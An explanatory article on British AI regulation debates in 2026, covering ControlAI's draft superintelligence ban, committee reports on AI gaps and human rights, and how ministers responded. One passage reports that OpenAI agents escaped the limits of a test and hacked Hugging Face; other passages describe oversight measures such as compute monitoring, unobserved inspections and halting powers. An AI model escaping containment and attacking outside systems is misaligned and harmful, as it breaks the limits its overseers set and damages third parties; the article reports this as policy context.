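Sobel argued in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that Labour's promised AI bill should make it illegal to pursue superintelligence. On 8 September 2026 he presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drew up, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The group had help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, and its *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes the ban as a first step towards an international agreement.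 ControlAI published its draft before Sobel presented the bill, so his version may differ in places.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities (the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police). This definition is based on power over the state, whereas most definitions of superintelligence are based on ability. The bill would therefore allow an AI that outperformed every scientist but could not threaten the state, and might ban a much narrower system that could disable the army's communications.

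Deliberately or recklessly developing such a system would be a crime, as would deploying or running one. Meaning well or following a voluntary safety code would be no defence. Individuals could go to prison for life. A court could fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and would normally have to order the model's destruction.

Nobody is known to have built a superintelligence, so the draft would have most of its early effect through its rules on the steps towards one. It lists four abilities as warning signs when an AI can exercise them without meaningful human direction:

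- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into causing serious harm
- acquiring money or other financial resources
- developing dangerous technologies, such as biological weapons

Anyone who set out to materially improve one of these abilities would commit the main offence. Developers would also have to take precautions set by ministers, such as filtering their training data.

The draft separately bans automated AI research, with the same penalties. A company could still use AI to help build its next model if a person had approved the goals and methods before each important stage. Leading developers already give AI a large share of this work, so they might have to change their practices as soon as the rule took effect, at least for research done in Britain.

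The government would detect violations by monitoring the supply of computing power. The home secretary would designate major suppliers, such as data centre companies, which would have to record who their customers were, how much computing power each used and, if known, the purpose. Any supplier that suspected a customer of breaking the law would have to report the suspicion, much as banks must report suspected money laundering. The government could then learn of a large training run even if the developer did not disclose it.

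Inspectors could enter business premises and test AI systems there. They could also bar the developer from watching, which would make it harder to train a model to pass the test. If a dangerous ability was approaching a level that threatened national security, the home secretary could order a developer to stop for up to six months, even if the developer had broken no law. The home secretary could also renew the order.

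### Objections to the ban

People need to know what the law forbids before they risk life in prison for it, but the definition in ControlAI's draft depends on what a system can do, which developers often discover only after training it. The draft partly addresses this by focusing on the four abilities, which ministers could set tests for, and by requiring protection for people who report accidental breaches.

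But the four abilities make the ban much wider. Suppose a British security firm builds an AI that breaks into its clients' networks to find weaknesses before criminals do. Improving that product means improving its ability to hack, and the firm's good intentions would not be a defence. A bank whose AI invests money without supervision might have a similar problem. Parliament could exempt legitimate work, but each exemption would need careful limits, because a developer of general-purpose models could also claim to be working on cyber defence.

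General progress is even harder to exempt. An AI that becomes better at writing software usually becomes better at finding flaws in it, so even a developer with no interest in hacking could improve a forbidden ability. Under the draft, ministers must account for such side effects when they set precautions, and a court would presume that a developer had created a substantial risk if a listed ability had materially improved. This might prevent anyone in Britain from building more capable general-purpose models. Supporters of a ban may accept this, but it would go far beyond stopping superintelligence.

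Today's largest training runs are difficult to hide because they need so many specialised chips, which favours ControlAI's approach. But monitoring suppliers' records will become less effective if developers learn to produce the same abilities with much less computing power.

Kanishka Narayan, speaking for the government, objected that Britain lacks the electricity and data centres to build superintelligence anyway. The draft would not cover work done wholly abroad, so a ban could leave the most important training runs untouched. But it would cover a project if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work took place in Britain. A model that Google DeepMind's staff designed at its London headquarters could therefore fall under the ban even if the chips were abroad.

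The company could respond by moving those staff abroad. Britain would then be unable to regulate one of the few frontier developers now within its reach, and the world would be no safer unless the new host country had a similar ban. To address this, ControlAI's draft would oblige ministers to seek a worldwide prohibition with inspections and to hold at least two ministerial meetings on the subject each year. The ban's value therefore depends mostly on whether it would persuade other governments, which is the hardest part of the case to prove in advance.

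### The letter and the missing debate

Ministers refused to support the bill from the start. On the day Sobel presented it, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was leaving room for narrower action on national security risks. The letter that Stan reported a week later, from more than 70 MPs and peers, asked Andy Burnham to reconsider.

The party mix of the signatories is unclear, so the letter is weak evidence of how far support for a ban crosses party lines. It also did not threaten the government's large Commons majority, especially as some signatories were peers.

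Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on 13 November, but the Commons does not seem to have debated it. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) is about a debate on 19 November, which would not have been the first if MPs had already debated the bill in the chamber. Bills low on a Friday list often come up only after time for debate has run out, when a single MP can stop one by shouting "object".

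Lake, the Plaid Cymru MP who had backed a global ban in 2025, secured his debate through the Backbench Business Committee, which allocates debating time to subjects backbenchers choose. He planned to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems and restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence". Such debates put an issue on the record and require a minister to respond, but they cannot change the law.

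### The human rights committee

MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights also asked for an AI bill that September, for very different reasons. Their report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), followed an inquiry that began in July 2025, held ten hearings and received more than 70 written submissions. It concentrates on harms that people already suffer, such as sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without good reason.

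The committee found many laws that might apply to such cases but no single body to coordinate them. A person turned down for a job may not know that the employer used AI, and the employer may be unable to explain the software's decision. The committee also thought powerful developers had too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that buy their systems, although developers are often better able to prevent harm.

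The human rights committee called for a dedicated AI bill that would create a new regulator and ban the most dangerous uses. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the regulator would oversee the whole supply chain, from the developer to the organisation using the product. According to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026), the committee made 20 recommendations, including a duty on developers to look for and deal with risks, and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions.

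Regulation at the point of use already puts responsibility on employers, hospitals and police forces. The committee's complaint about liability is an argument for going further, and it applies to ordinary recruitment software as much as to frontier models. The committee's bill would therefore cover many more companies than Labour's pledge, and ministers would probably need longer to prepare it. Peter Kyle delayed a narrower bill in 2025 when he decided to combine safety with copyright.

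### Ten gaps in the rules

The Commons Business and Trade Committee examined AI's effect on jobs before turning to frontier AI. It finished taking evidence for *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) on 8 July, when it questioned Narayan and two other ministers. Three months later, after a run of resignations and warnings from AI companies' own staff, it opened an inquiry into safety.

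Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke first to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 13 October, explaining the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). AISI and government officials appeared last. The committee agreed its first report, *Guardrails for growth*, only four weeks later and published it on 18 November. The committee has seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats.

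The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's rules. The table explains each one and compares it with ControlAI's draft, which would fill only some of them.

| Gap | What is missing | What ControlAI's draft would do |
|---|---|---|
| Harms and acceptable risk | An official decision on how much risk is too much | Define superintelligence, but set no limits for most other harms |
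| Access to models | A legal right for the state to examine a model | Let inspectors demand access |
| Independent verification | Outside checks on companies' safety claims | Let inspectors run tests in private |
| Training and internal use | Controls on models before release, including containment | Require precautions in training and ban automated AI research |
| Evidence before release | A duty to show that a model is safe | Nothing specific |
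| Incident reporting | A duty to report when something goes wrong | Make computing suppliers report suspected crimes, and encourage developers to report their own |
| Power to stop | Authority to restrict or halt a model's use | Allow suspension notices and emergency orders |
| Irreversible release | Safeguards for models that nobody can recall | Nothing specific |
| Liability and redress | A clear route to compensation | Punish offenders, but not compensate victims |
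| Whistleblowers | Enough protection for staff who speak out | Protect them from retaliation and, on conditions, prosecution |

If AISI finds a dangerous flaw but nobody can halt the model, the company can ignore the finding. A power to halt models is of little use if the regulator learns about an accident from the news. Closing these gaps would take a public body with legal powers both to examine models and to stop them.

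Most safety rules apply when a company sells a product, which leaves a gap on internal use now that developers use unreleased models for their own research. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, asked in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the attack. A law that applied only from release might not have covered it.

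Open-weight models raise the opposite problem, because the developer gives up control on release. The business committee warned that Chinese open-weight models are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control. Britain could forbid a British company to publish such a model, but it would have much more trouble keeping out one that a Chinese company had already put online.

The committee recommended action on each gap and suggested that five approaches might be necessary together:

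- targeted laws for known risks
- a general duty on developers to prevent harm
- a set of digital rights
- criminal penalties for misusing models
- an international convention

The general duty could work like British health and safety law, which requires employers to deal with reasonably foreseeable dangers even if Parliament has not listed them. That would partly address the worry that AI rules go out of date, although courts and companies would need time to work out what the duty required.

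### The case for restraint

The business committee cites estimates by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points to annual growth in British labour productivity. The upper estimate would be worth up to £38 billion in additional output each year. Over-regulation that delayed these gains would hurt patients and workers as well as technology companies.

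The Tony Blair Institute thinks that trust in AI and use of it reinforce each other. If so, rules that keep useful tools off the market could also prevent the experience that makes people trust them. The committee, by contrast, argues that people will not adopt AI until they trust it. Narayan had taken a similar position in February, when he told MPs that Britain could capture the opportunity "only if people adopt it with trust", according to UK Parliament. Ministers and the committee therefore disagree more about whether trust requires a law than about whether it matters.

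Industry bodies have not opposed every kind of rule. *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, by the technology trade association techUK, highlighted the Lords committee's 2024 advice to "regulate proportionately" and develop accredited standards and common auditing methods. Common standards would let a small company prove its product's safety to every customer in the same way, but they would not on their own force a frontier developer to accept an audit.

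Another reason for restraint is that the largest companies might write the rules. SCL reported that the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee saw a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its advantage. The committee noted that developers of open and closed models were each seeking rules that favoured them. A costly licence, for example, might be a minor expense for Google but keep a new competitor out. The committee proposed making competition an explicit aim of AI policy and requiring more transparency inside government.

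That concern became more pressing in 2026, when Matt Clifford, who wrote Keir Starmer's AI plan, took a global lobbying role with Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what prevented him from sharing commercially valuable information. Her letter shows how closely the government's AI advisers are connected to the companies the government may have to regulate. It does not show that Anthropic used Clifford to influence the AI bill, or even that the company opposed one.

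MPs who put present harms first can still favour more regulation. In the December 2025 debate (Hansard, 2025), the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed said that Britain can audit services that people provide but lacks similar ways to enforce rules when an AI tool provides them. He wanted wider regulation and new methods of enforcement, and the human rights committee wanted a new regulator. They disagree with ControlAI mainly about priorities, which matter because ministers have limited time for legislation and may feel they have dealt with AI after passing one bill.

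### What moved ministers

The campaign's busiest fortnight produced little visible change in policy. Sobel presented his bill on 8 September. On 11 September, PoliticsHome's opinion piece *We must legislate to ensure the AI revolution delivers for us all* (2026) asked how technology was working "For Us", which had been Burnham's by-election slogan. The human rights committee reported on 14 September, news of the parliamentarians' letter came on 15 September, and Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, wrote to Narayan on 16 September.

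Narayan (2026) replied a week later, confirming that he had not written to cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before. He had published a newspaper article instead. Ministers normally write to colleagues for their agreement before announcing a new policy, so the pressure had apparently not yet led him to propose a law.

Ministers did act on cyber security, proposing new powers over AI in October through a bill already before Parliament. Sobel and ControlAI may have helped by spending months presenting AI as a threat to national security. But the government was already exploring narrower measures on the day Sobel presented his bill, and a rise in cyberattacks would have given it reason to act without him.

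Burnham gave his own explanation for going further on 30 November. In the transcript published by Byrne, he credited AISI's letter, conversations with AI companies and discussions with other leaders. He did not mention ControlAI, Sobel or the two committees. Politicians do not always acknowledge who influenced them, but AISI's private advice and the companies' alarm probably influenced him more than the signatures did. AISI and the companies told him something new about the technology, whereas the campaigners were mostly asking him to act on warnings he had already heard.

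The business committee is more likely to have influenced Burnham's proposals. Byrne told him that his four principles echoed the committee's report, published 12 days earlier, and two of them do resemble its proposals on independent verification and incident reporting. But AISI had given evidence to the committee, so Burnham and the committee may have taken these ideas from the same experts. Burnham left out the committee's more demanding proposals, including a legal right of access to models and a power to halt them.

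Alongside the report, Byrne's committee asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety during its 2027 G20 presidency.
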